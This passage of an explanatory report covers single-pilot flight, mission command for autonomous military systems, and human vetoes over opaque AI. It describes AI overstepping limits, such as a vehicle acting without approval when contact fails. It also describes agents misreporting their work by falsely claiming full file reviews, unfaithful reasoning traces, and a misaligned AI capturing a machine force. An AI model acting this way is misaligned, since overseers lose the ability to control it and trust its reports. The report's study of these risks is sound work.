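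Pilots' unions can use the same survey to argue the opposite, since nobody would notice if a lone pilot dozed off. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) calls smaller cockpit crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" in *Safety Starts With 2*, and wants at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. A second pilot also helps with failures that designers didn't foresee and so couldn't automate a response to. Simons and Maher (2025) add medical objections in a paper hosted by the American pilots' union ALPA. They argue that sensors cannot reliably detect incapacitation and that data from flights with extra pilots do not predict the effects of being alone for hours. A lone pilot may also need the toilet before the resting pilot has fully woken up.

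Zon and Roelen expect no economic benefit from having one pilot rest while the other flies alone unless regulators let crews work longer in return for the extra rest. But if a flight depended on that rest to stay within its legal hours, waking a colleague early could force it to land before reaching its destination. The longer hours would therefore make a lone pilot more reluctant to ask for help.

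### Rules and automatic landing by late 2026

The study feeds into a rule-making task at EASA. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was moving towards AI requirements for specific areas of aviation, and that developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne. Such systems could support two pilots as well as replace one. Opposition to removing a pilot has also broadened, as the ITF has brought cabin crew, air traffic controllers and engineers into its campaign, according to the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

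On 29 September 2026, the US FAA withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations certified for two, according to *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft* (Htin, 2026). *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the exemption was 40 years old and covered about 1,250 aircraft. The decision is weak evidence about new automation, because these are old designs and regulators have certified several newer small jets for one pilot.

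Garmin's Autoland, fitted to some small aircraft, can choose a nearby airport, fly there and land if the pilot collapses. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. In December 2025 it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. Autoland automatically radioed that the pilot was incapacitated, but the operator said both pilots were conscious and had chosen to leave the system in control.

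Autoland takes over from a pilot but does not cross-check the pilot's decisions, so it would not have flagged the choice of Lisbon while the pilot was still awake and entering commands. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck reason that a single-pilot airliner would need to be able to fly itself from takeoff to landing in case its pilot collapsed. The pilot would then be there mainly to make decisions that nobody had foreseen, which are the ones software is least able to check.

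## Commanding machines by stating intent

An airliner that could fly itself from takeoff to landing would still need someone to tell it where to go, and might have to follow that instruction after its pilot had collapsed. Armies have a similar problem when commanders can't see or reach their subordinates. Many use mission command, in which the commander states the intent and leaves the method to the subordinate. Some researchers now want to command machines in the same way.

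### What mission command asks of people

Hepworth and colleagues trace mission command to the Prussian army of about 150 years ago and its concept of *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. Some German units practised it in both world wars. NATO has since made it the alliance's overall philosophy of command, although Western armies apply it quite differently.

A commander begins by stating the intent, a short account of the operation's purpose, method and desired end state. Orders then specify the result each subordinate must achieve, but not how to achieve it. Subordinates must also exercise disciplined initiative, acting independently to achieve the end state within the commander's limits. For example, a platoon might have orders to hold a bridge so that a convoy can cross. If the convoy takes another road, holding the bridge no longer serves the intent.

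A superior using mission command may be unable to step in the way an attending physician in a trauma unit can, so the approach relies more on preparation. Commander and subordinates need to understand the problem the same way and accept the same risks. They also need to trust each other, and in Australian doctrine that trust depends on competence at the task.

### Whether a machine can meet each principle

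Hepworth and colleagues rate machines on six principles of mission command and compare their ratings with those that Robert Bunker published in 2020. They are more optimistic than Bunker on four:

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine can't trust the commander |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense | A machine can have a working model of the mission, its limits and the intent |
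| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | The intent sets goals and limits for the machine's choices |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders give a result and constraints without a method |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | A machine can solve a local problem by working from the intent |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | A machine can calculate risks and compare options |

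Human subordinates need to trust their commander partly because they will hesitate to take risks if they expect blame for failure. A machine doesn't need that reassurance, so its lack of trust in the commander may matter less than it seems. The commander's confidence in the machine is more important. Pfaff argues in *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) that armed forces should base this confidence less on a model's reliability alone and more on how well people and machines adapt together under uncertainty.

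The rating for shared understanding is harder to accept because, as Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have measured it only by asking people how well they understand the machine. There is no agreed way to measure how well the machine understands the mission, so a commander can't yet check that people and machine understand it the same way.

A machine can accept risk only in part. It can estimate the chance that an enemy will see it on a given road, and it can stay within the risk a commander allows. But accepting a risk also means being willing to bear the consequences, and a machine has nothing at stake, as Joe and colleagues said of nuclear control rooms.

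### One order and its literal reading

Hepworth and colleagues base their revised ratings partly on a fictional battle. A wounded soldier is unconscious and needs surgery, but enemy air defences rule out air evacuation. Sending other soldiers would take more people out of the fight, so the commander uses an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle proposes three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered off-road track, and a slow, well-hidden one over steep terrain. The commander compares their travel times and risks, chooses the track and gives the order in ordinary speech.

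The order below keeps close to theirs, with the purpose written out. The last column shows what could go wrong if the vehicle followed the words and nothing else:

| Part of the order | What the commander says | Where a literal reading fails |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Get the soldier to surgery alive, stay under cover and avoid delay | It doesn't say which matters most if they conflict |
| Method | Take the partly covered track | The track may be impassable |
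| Limit | Put concealment ahead of speed | The vehicle could hide under the trees until dark while the soldier dies |
| Report back | Report immediately if the risk of detection rises above normal limits | The radio signal could itself help the enemy find the vehicle |
| Report back | If a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time, notify me with a recommendation | Slowing down is not a change of route, so a much longer delay would need no report; "notify" also doesn't say whether to wait for an answer |

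In the story, the commander wants concealment to come first only within the time available for the mission, but leaves that condition out of the order. A human driver would assume it without thinking. The order also omits what to do if the soldier's condition worsens.

A modern language model would probably supply it too, since it would infer that the purpose of the order is to get the casualty to surgery, not to hide under trees. But a system that fills gaps in an order can fill them wrongly, and may do so when the commander can't correct it.

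Further along the track, a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7% to the journey. The vehicle radios the commander, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves when the vehicle is already partway round. Hepworth and colleagues see this as the kind of disciplined initiative a good human subordinate would show.

That is a reasonable judgement about an ambulance, because waiting could kill the patient. But the order didn't cover lost contact, and the vehicle relaxed the commander's limits when contact was lost. If an armed vehicle did the same, an enemy could loosen its limits by jamming the radio. Under the invented working agreement for diversion software, by contrast, no answer meant no. A commander therefore needs to state in each order what silence means.

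The story illustrates what the proposal would involve, but it isn't evidence that a machine would behave this well, because the vehicle's actions are fictional.

### Control or command

Diplomats and researchers have more often asked for meaningful human control. The idea arose from a fear that autonomous weapons could roam a wide area for long periods without human supervision. It has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues describe it as a relationship in which a human directly supervises a system and can intervene. They report that most definitions share four features: the operator has the training and information to make sound decisions, the operator has the means and time to intervene, the system is predictable and reliable under extensive testing, and an accountability framework covers the system from design to retirement.

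Hepworth and colleagues propose an alternative, meaningful human command, in which the commander states an intent and the machine acts on its own within it. The machine could split its task into parts and assign them to other machines. Robots would have the equivalent of a rank, indicating what they are fit to do and how much initiative they may take. Hepworth and colleagues credit the term to Devitt (2023), who wanted commanders to write advance directives for a machine, like those patients write in case they later can't speak for themselves.

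The best argument for human control is that a person can stop a mistake nobody foresaw. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, wants a human to remain the ultimate decision-maker, partly because the laws of war require attackers to weigh harm to civilians. In one of Visser's scenarios, the pilots of two F-35s lose contact with headquarters on their way to a strike. They assess their fuel, the threats and the risk to bystanders, decide to continue by a safer approach, and release missiles that steer themselves to the target. A force that is willing to send pilots can therefore leave the decision with a human even when contact with headquarters is lost.

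The best argument for command is that control may be impossible when it is most needed. Constant supervision requires a radio link that an enemy can jam, and waiting for a human loses the speed that makes the machine useful. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) expects advanced AI to make war faster than human thought, which would make commander's intent decisive. Officers also don't supervise every action of their human subordinates, and armies already assign responsibility through the chain of command.

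The two ideas overlap more than this suggests. Meaningful control doesn't require remote steering, and the commander in the evacuation receives updates and can change the order while the radio works. The two differ mainly when the link fails or the human is too slow. A supervised system should then stop or do something predictable, while a commanded one should keep pursuing the intent. The better choice depends on whether stopping or a mistaken action would do more harm, so it would often differ for an ambulance and a weapon.

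A deeper objection is that stating an intent to a system that may misread it isn't command. Command authority includes the right to have one's decisions carried out, so a commander whose machine does something else has only expressed a wish. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a 2012 Pentagon directive that partly recognises this problem. The directive's definition of an "unintended engagement" covers harm to people or objects that operators did not mean to target, including civilian harm beyond what the commander's intent allows.

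People also misread orders, so the objection, taken strictly, would rule out commanding them too. The judgment should depend on how often a subordinate misreads orders, how much harm follows, and whether anyone can find out beforehand. Officers can predict how people with the same training will interpret an order. Hepworth and colleagues don't expect to predict everything a machine will do, and would instead use constraints to shape its choices. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Agentic Database and Military Command* asks whether such systems could apply ethical principles consistently under stress or deliberate interference, and how anyone would verify this.

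In the evacuation, the vehicle repeats its mission, route and main limits before it leaves. This "back brief" is a normal part of mission command, but a system can repeat an order correctly and still misunderstand it. A better check would be for the commander to ask what the vehicle would do if the soldier's blood pressure fell, the track were blocked or the radio failed. The commander would then have learned about the detour before it happened.

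### What human subordinates add

Human armies combine a general duty to obey with a little room for independent judgement, according to *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026). A soldier may question an order that doesn't fit the situation, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is manifestly unlawful. Torges calls this independence a safety valve for the rare case when someone higher up has gone wrong.

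The best-known example is from 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported what looked like an American missile launch. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and didn't alert his superiors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that he knew the system was new and untested, and had time to doubt its single alert. He was right, but another officer might have passed the warning on, so this kind of protection depends a good deal on who is on duty.

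Human subordinates also differ from one another. If thirty soldiers receive an ambiguous order, some will probably notice the ambiguity and ask, but thirty vehicles running the same model may all misread it in the same way. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this loss of diversity "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that people who think differently can recognise things that shared models can't.

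Designers could also train machines to refuse. In *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, Davidson (2026) imagines a general who orders an AI system to send a corps of autonomous vehicles to seize the US Capitol. Refusing seems clearly right. Davidson then supposes that the general produces an authenticated opinion that the deployment is lawful, from the Justice Department office whose legal advice binds the executive branch, but the AI system finds the reasoning unsound. Obeying may help a coup, while refusing would put the system's own reading of the law above that of a legitimate legal authority.

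Human officers could face the same dilemma, but they wouldn't all resolve it the same way. A single model's answer would apply to the whole corps, so a mistake would be much more serious. That mistake could deliver the capital to the plotters or leave a lawful government without an army. Even a model that judged legality perfectly would not prevent every disaster. In another of Davidson's scenarios, an AI system receives a fully lawful order to put the entire automated US military under the control of one terminal, which a thief could use as easily as its rightful holder.

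### Concentrating the risk at the top

Torges describes an army as a network in which each level breaks an order into smaller ones. "Take and hold this island" eventually becomes a course for one ship and a target for one gun. Machines are starting to replace people at the bottom of this network, where one crewed aircraft can direct several autonomous drones. Next, a lead machine could receive an order to suppress the air defences in a sector and divide the work among the drones itself. If machines continued to replace people at higher levels, one human might eventually command a force made up entirely of machines.

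Such a force would be fast and coherent, but a corrupt order would meet no resistance. A hacker, a commander planning a coup or a misaligned AI system could gain control of the force by capturing its top command. Torges argues that the danger grows well before that point, because it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force.

Suppose an unlawful plan needs 300 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody stops it is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. If the plan needs only three people, that chance rises to about 97%. Real soldiers influence each other, so 300 of them provide less protection than this. Soldiers have also obeyed in many coups, but the plotters had to persuade or deceive many more people than they would if machines did most of the work.

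Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from the control of nuclear weapons, which also place overwhelming force in a few hands:

| Safeguard | What it does | Illustration for a commander with 200 armed drones |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Ensures that the force acts only on genuine orders | The drones accept only orders with the right cryptographic signature |
| Containment | Limits how much of the force one compromised point can reach | The commander's codes don't work on the neighbouring unit's drones, which also run different software |
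| Soundness of command | Checks whether the order itself should go ahead | A second officer must agree before an attack, or the drones refuse clearly unlawful targets |

Commanders have good reason to want the first two, which protect their control against hackers and faulty machines. Soundness of command restricts the commanders themselves, yet it usually needs their agreement. A commander planning a coup would resist it, but an honest one might too, because the second officer could be out of contact during an attack or a drone could wrongly refuse a lawful order.

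Torges makes a theoretical argument about forces that don't yet exist and assumes that the machines are perfectly loyal. Designers could instead build them to refuse some orders, one of the measures Torges lists. If commanders resist such limits, a legislature or another outside body would have to impose them.

### The rules in late 2026

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. The Department of Defense's 2023 revision requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't say that a human must approve every attack. According to CNAS (2023), an American think tank, the quoted phrase did not change in the revision and has been central to the US position at the United Nations.

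The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't apply to the evacuation vehicle if it carried no weapons. It also excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems, which could leave out software that plans an attack or divides an order among drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

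On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rapid revision could put US and allied forces at risk, and asked about safeguards if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more limited update. The Pentagon is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed in October. Vincent (2026) reported on the next steps in December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

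The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes stricter rules in a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, intervention and manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but the ban would not cover choosing nuclear targets.

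Most of these requirements would protect the commander's control over the weapon. The draft also requires systems to comply with the law of armed conflict. This requirement comes closest to Torges's soundness of command, but it does not settle whether a machine should refuse an unlawful order or its commander should simply not give one.

Officials have also opposed limits set by suppliers. In January, Hegseth told the department to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March, after the company refused to remove safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The dispute fits Torges's expectation that those in command will resist restrictions on themselves, although a supplier's safeguards aren't the same as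 a subordinate's refusal.

By 2025, the United Nations group of government experts on autonomous weapons had moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allows closer supervision of some weapons than others. States could agree to this wording and still disagree about whether an armed vehicle may continue its mission after losing contact.

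China supported a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, but Hepworth and colleagues note that it defined these weapons by implausible criteria, so the ban might have covered very little. The Irregular Warfare Center accuses Beijing of building military AI while declining to define its limits. It adds that a US-backed political declaration on responsible military AI remains in place but seems to receive little attention.

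The two countries have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes a 2024 joint statement in which they said that AI systems should not have authority to launch these weapons. This keeps the final decision with a human, but it doesn't restrict the use of AI in the warnings and advice that reach that person. Petrov could doubt his computer partly because he knew how little it had been tested.

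## Partners whose reasoning cannot be fully inspected

Petrov could doubt the missile warning without knowing how the computer had reached it. Crews often have to judge an opaque partner in the same way, meaning an automated partner whose steps from input to output they cannot fully inspect.

### Four things a crew may not see

The crew may not know what data the system used. In the diversion experiment, the software that recommended Hanover had no information about other flights heading there. A list of inputs beside the recommendation would have shown this without explaining the calculation.

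The system's current mode or goal may also be unclear. Battiste and colleagues say transparency includes knowing the mode as well as understanding the system's general logic. A label showing the current goal would have helped the participant who was unsure what their diversion planner was prioritising.

When most people call a system a black box, they mean that they can't follow the steps of its reasoning. Those steps can be hard to follow even in simple software, as the researchers who tuned the diversion software's weights found. A language model's answer comes from billions of calculations that nobody can yet fully interpret.

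Finally, the crew may not know in which situations the system performs badly. Mosier and colleagues point out that the alerting logic on Qantas Flight 32 could not take the wider situation into account.

Designers can display a system's data and mode, and test for its limits, even if nobody can follow its reasoning. This information is often more useful to a crew than the reasoning. For example, a pilot who knows that the software has no traffic data knows what to check, but might not work that out from a long list of weights.

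### Human colleagues are opaque too

A captain can't inspect a first officer's reasoning, and people are often wrong about why they did something. Crews have other grounds for relying on a colleague, but only some of these apply to machines, so it may be fair to ask more of a machine.

Shared training probably matters most among strangers. A captain who has never met the first officer knows roughly which courses and examinations the officer has passed, and has probably made many of the same mistakes. Knowing how a company trained a language model helps the captain much less in predicting where it will go wrong.

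A captain can question a colleague and notice hesitation. A language model will answer questions too, but its answers can be just as fluent when they are wrong.

A machine can have a more extensive track record than a human partner, because testers can put the same system through thousands of cases, while a first officer may face only a few real emergencies in a career. However, a software update can change how the system behaves, so results from the old version apply only partly to the new one.

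Sanctions work on people because a first officer who bluffs could lose a licence or die in the resulting crash. A machine has nothing at stake. Its manufacturer does, but that pressure affects the design of the next version, not the machine's behaviour during the flight.

The objection is right that a crew can rely on a partner without being able to inspect its reasoning. But of the reasons a crew has for relying on a human partner, only the track record clearly applies to machines too, so the crew needs something to replace the other reasons.

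### What a real veto needs

A common safeguard is to let a person reject the machine's output. This works only if the person is told about the output before it takes effect, has reasons to doubt it that don't come from the machine, has time to respond, and has the authority to overrule it.

Notice means knowing what the system is doing or about to do. The Lion Air crew could not know this about MCAS, because nobody had told them it existed. A signal is not enough if the crew can't interpret it. In 2007 a warning light came on in an American Airlines MD-82 climbing out of St Louis, because an engine's starter valve had stuck open. Mosier and colleagues report that the pilots were unsure what the light meant and did not consult the checklist for it. Moments later the engine fire alarm sounded, apparently to the first officer's surprise.

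Independent grounds are reasons for doubt that come from outside the machine's output. One user of NASA's diversion planner liked being able to compare its ratings with the airport's weather broadcast, because "you don't just blindly trust". A pilot who sees only the planner's display can still reject its advice, but has little basis for doing so.

A pilot with only five seconds to respond to a collision advisory lacks the time to object. Standing means others recognise a person's right to object and don't punish them for using it. The Pan Am first officer had notice, good grounds and enough time, but he lacked standing because his chief pilot threatened his job for speaking up.

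Missing grounds do more harm in some crew arrangements than in others:

| Arrangement | What its safety mainly depends on | What happens if the human has no independent grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The machine acts only if a human approves | The human's judgement of each proposal | Approval becomes a formality, although the machine still waits for it |
| The machine acts unless a human vetoes in time | The same judgement, made before time runs out | The machine in effect decides, because nobody has a reason to object |
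| A lone pilot uses software as a second opinion | Two separate views of the situation | A disagreement doesn't tell the pilot who is wrong |
| A senior lends the lead and can take it back, as in the trauma unit | The senior's own view of the patient | The senior doesn't know when to step in |
| Human and machine each do a separate part | The competence of each at its own part | Little changes until one part fails |
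| A narrow system acts in an emergency, as Auto GCAS does | Testing and accurate data | Little changes, because the pilot's veto is only a backup |

Approval and timed vetoes are weakened most when the human cannot fully inspect the system's reasoning, because their safety depends mainly on the human's judgement. They can also mislead the people who rely on them. An airline that requires a captain's approval may believe the captain is independently checking the system's decisions when the captain is only signing them off.

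### When a veto makes decisions worse

Even someone with a real veto can make the results worse by using it. Suppose a machine is right with probability a. A human overrides 30% of its errors and 5% of its correct outputs, and is right in 80% of those overrides. The change in accuracy is the share of decisions the human gets right by overriding, minus the share the machine would have got right:

0.8 × [0.3 × (1 − a) + 0.05 × a] − 0.05 × a = 0.24 − 0.25 × a

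For 10,000 decisions, this gives:

| | Machine right 95% of the time | Machine right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 500 | 100 |
| Errors the human overrides | 150 | 30 |
| Errors the human puts right | 120 | 24 |
| Correct outputs the human overrides | 475 | 495 |
| Correct outputs the human replaces with wrong ones | 95 | 99 |
| Change in correct decisions | +25 | −75 |
| Change in accuracy | +0.25 points | −0.75 points |

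The human is equally skilled in both columns. The better machine makes fewer errors for the human to catch, but it produces about as many correct outputs that the human could veto by mistake. With these figures, the veto stops helping once the machine is right more than 96% of the time.

The percentages are invented, and the result depends on several assumptions. The calculation keeps override rates fixed, although people may override a machine less as it improves. It also assumes that the human is right in 80% of overrides, whether or not the machine was right. That is possible only if a question can have more than one acceptable answer, as when either of two airports would be suitable. If each question had only one right and one wrong answer, every override of a correct output would be a mistake, and the veto would lower accuracy by 3.25 percentage points for the first machine and 4.65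 for the second.

The calculation also counts every error equally. The human with the better machine introduces 99 errors and removes 24, so the veto is worth having if the removed errors are, on average, more than about four times as harmful as the introduced ones. A pilot's veto over a route into a mountain could easily meet that threshold, but a veto over the choice between two good airports might not. As with the braking model, whether the veto is worth having depends on how often each party is wrong and how harmful each mistake is.

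Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that for questions with two possible answers, a human and a machine together are more accurate than either alone if and only if the human overrides more wrong answers than correct ones. The proof assumes that the machine is more accurate than the human and that its answer stands whenever the human agrees with it.

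This condition is hard to meet because a good machine makes so few errors. If the machine is right 95% of the time, the human must be more than 19 times as likely to override an error as a correct output. If it is right 99% of the time, that ratio must be more than 99. In the example, it is only six.

### How people and AI do together

Campagner and colleagues checked their condition against seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. In three studies, the combination outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who overrode its correct answers at least as often as its wrong ones.

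In two of the three successes, the clinicians were already more accurate than the AI, and the gains were about 1.5% and 3%. The third gain was 9%, but that study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 X-ray images. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI, so they are better evidence of how clinicians respond to advice than of how good current medical systems are.

The largest recent review found a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of generative AI experiments from 420 papers. They measured effects as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only the second comparison matters for a veto, and it rests on just 171 of the 1,955 results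 because few experiments tested the AI alone.

An earlier review by the same researchers, published in 2024, covered 106 experiments with mostly older kinds of AI and put the second figure at −0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when the human was the better party, the combination beat the human alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in decision tasks, while content creation showed gains, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken by themselves, showed no overall effect. The 2026 review makes it less likely that the problem was disappearing as AI improved.

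The results vary widely between experiments, so neither average predicts how a particular cockpit crew would perform. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This supports dividing the work rather than having a person check everything, but the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people override good advice from an AI system because they want to contribute, especially if they are responsible for the outcome, because they underestimate the system's accuracy, and because they tend to trust human judgement more. The desire to contribute would be hard to train out of a captain, who is legally responsible for the flight.

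### Whether explanations help people catch errors

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing people more of how a machine reached its answer helps them decide which outputs to override. In the study, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system, which combined one assessment based on photographs with another based on the car's specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two separate assessments. Half of each group also received written explanations.

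The combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so participants could not use agreement to judge whether to trust it. But those who could see that the assessments agreed followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Overall, the extra detail did not make people better at telling good advice from bad.

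Explanations improved the accuracy of decisions, but they also made people follow the advice more, which is enough to raise accuracy when the advice is usually right. A pilot who always obeyed the software would also become more accurate in this way, but would fly to the wrong airport whenever the software recommended it.

The experiment deliberately made agreement uninformative. In real systems, agreement between separate sources is often a sign of accuracy, so people would be right to give it some weight. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict and telling the user what a conflict means for reliability.

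Other recent experiments found that explanations persuade people without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studied people who had no means of checking an answer. Both the model's written reasoning and explanations produced afterwards made them more likely to accept an answer, correct or not. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning contained errors. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that tools for exploring an AI system's explanations increased over-reliance, partly by increasing users' understanding and trust.

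Evidence people can check for themselves looks more promising. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large 2025 experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Reliance on incorrect answers was lower when the answer cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust an AI system may be more inclined to look at the evidence.

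Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, found that people gained more from AI that explained itself (p = 0.002), but they report this only for the comparison with people working alone. In that comparison, the result could arise simply because people followed a better-performing AI more closely.

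None of these experiments tested a trained crew with its own instruments. A pilot who reads that an airport ranked first because of its light winds can check the wind, but most participants had no way to make such a check. An explanation may help a crew mainly by pointing to something the crew can verify.

### Whether models describe their own work accurately

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought may leave out something that influenced the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

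In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether 12 models with openly available weights mention in their reasoning the hints that change their answers. Young added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 39.7% of the time for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. Earlier tests had found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

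A crew would probably see only the final answer, which was less informative than the reasoning text. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. These rates are rough because different ways of classifying the same texts changed the overall result by up to 13 points.

The hints were also artificial, and the models could answer most of the questions without much written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. The written steps of a long fuel calculation may therefore show what the model did more accurately than the reasons it gives for a quick judgement. But reasoning does not necessarily become easier to monitor as AI advances. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder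 to monitor than its predecessor's.

AI agents also report on completed work, and these reports are easier to check because the software records every action. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service. All the files would have fitted in each model's working memory. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line found only in that file.

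The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading: 52.8% falsely claimed a full review, and 27.5% did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects planted by the researchers at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. Requiring agents to delegate to other agents increased the share of files read, but most reports from incomplete reviews were still misleading.

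A flight crew would face the same problem if an assistant reported that it had checked the notices for every nearby airport, though the test did not examine flight software. The pilots could not tell from the report whether the assistant had skipped the notice that Lisbon was closed.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined 5,115 sessions with coding agents and found that reports mentioned only 9.4% of the actions taken. A typical session had 59 actions, and its report made four claims. Some omission is unavoidable, since readers would not want all 59 actions listed. Reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions whose code a developer later had to change, so completeness alone is a poor guide to quality.

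It is more useful to judge a report by whether the evidence supports the claims it does make. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes the problem as an agent taking a real action but claiming a broader result than that action supports. In one case, an agent cut the output of a code-checking program to a single line stating that it had checked 236 files, which shows that the program ran but not what it found. The paper recommends that reports give evidence for each claimed result and list the remaining checks separately. For a flight diversion, an assistant could show the notices it had read and name the airports it had not checked.

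### Substitutes for inspection

A crew can work with a machine whose reasoning it can't inspect if it has other ways to know when the machine is likely to be wrong. One way is to keep the machine's scope narrow. Auto GCAS does one thing in one kind of emergency, so pilots can learn what to expect from it without studying its software. But MCAS was narrow too, and it failed because of a faulty sensor. The main reason to want a more general partner is that a narrow system can't help with problems outside its scope.

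Testing can establish the limits of a more general system if the tests resemble its real work. It takes about 300 independent trials without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000. Those trials provide little evidence about conditions they left out, such as several airports closing at once. In-Mind suggests that systems should tell their users which cases they handle well and which are difficult for them. This would help a captain more than an overall accuracy figure, which doesn't show when to be suspicious.

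Calibrated confidence goes further by warning people about individual cases. A system is calibrated if, for example, it is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. In-Mind notes that people often struggle to use percentages and may do better with "low", "medium" and "high".

Suppose the machine that is right 99% of the time marks 200 of its 10,000 outputs as uncertain, and 50 of its 100 errors are among them. The human decides only those 200 cases. If the human gets 80% of them right, that is 160 correct decisions instead of the machine's 150. Overall accuracy rises by 0.1 percentage points, whereas the unguided veto lowered it by 0.75. The gain disappears if the uncertain cases are also hard for people and the human gets only 75% of them right. Either way, the other 50 errors go unchecked.

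Displaying uncertainty has not worked this well in practice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes an experiment in which 400 people received a disclaimer, advice with uncertain words highlighted, or advice that only implied the answer. Each method reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but the methods generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the AI. Assigning uncertain cases to a person might work better than relying on the person to notice the highlighting.

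The remaining substitute is an independent second source. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues tested this method by recombining more than 41,000 existing decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. The method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with AI that explained its advice, and worse in three, all from a task in which people alone were barely better than chance.

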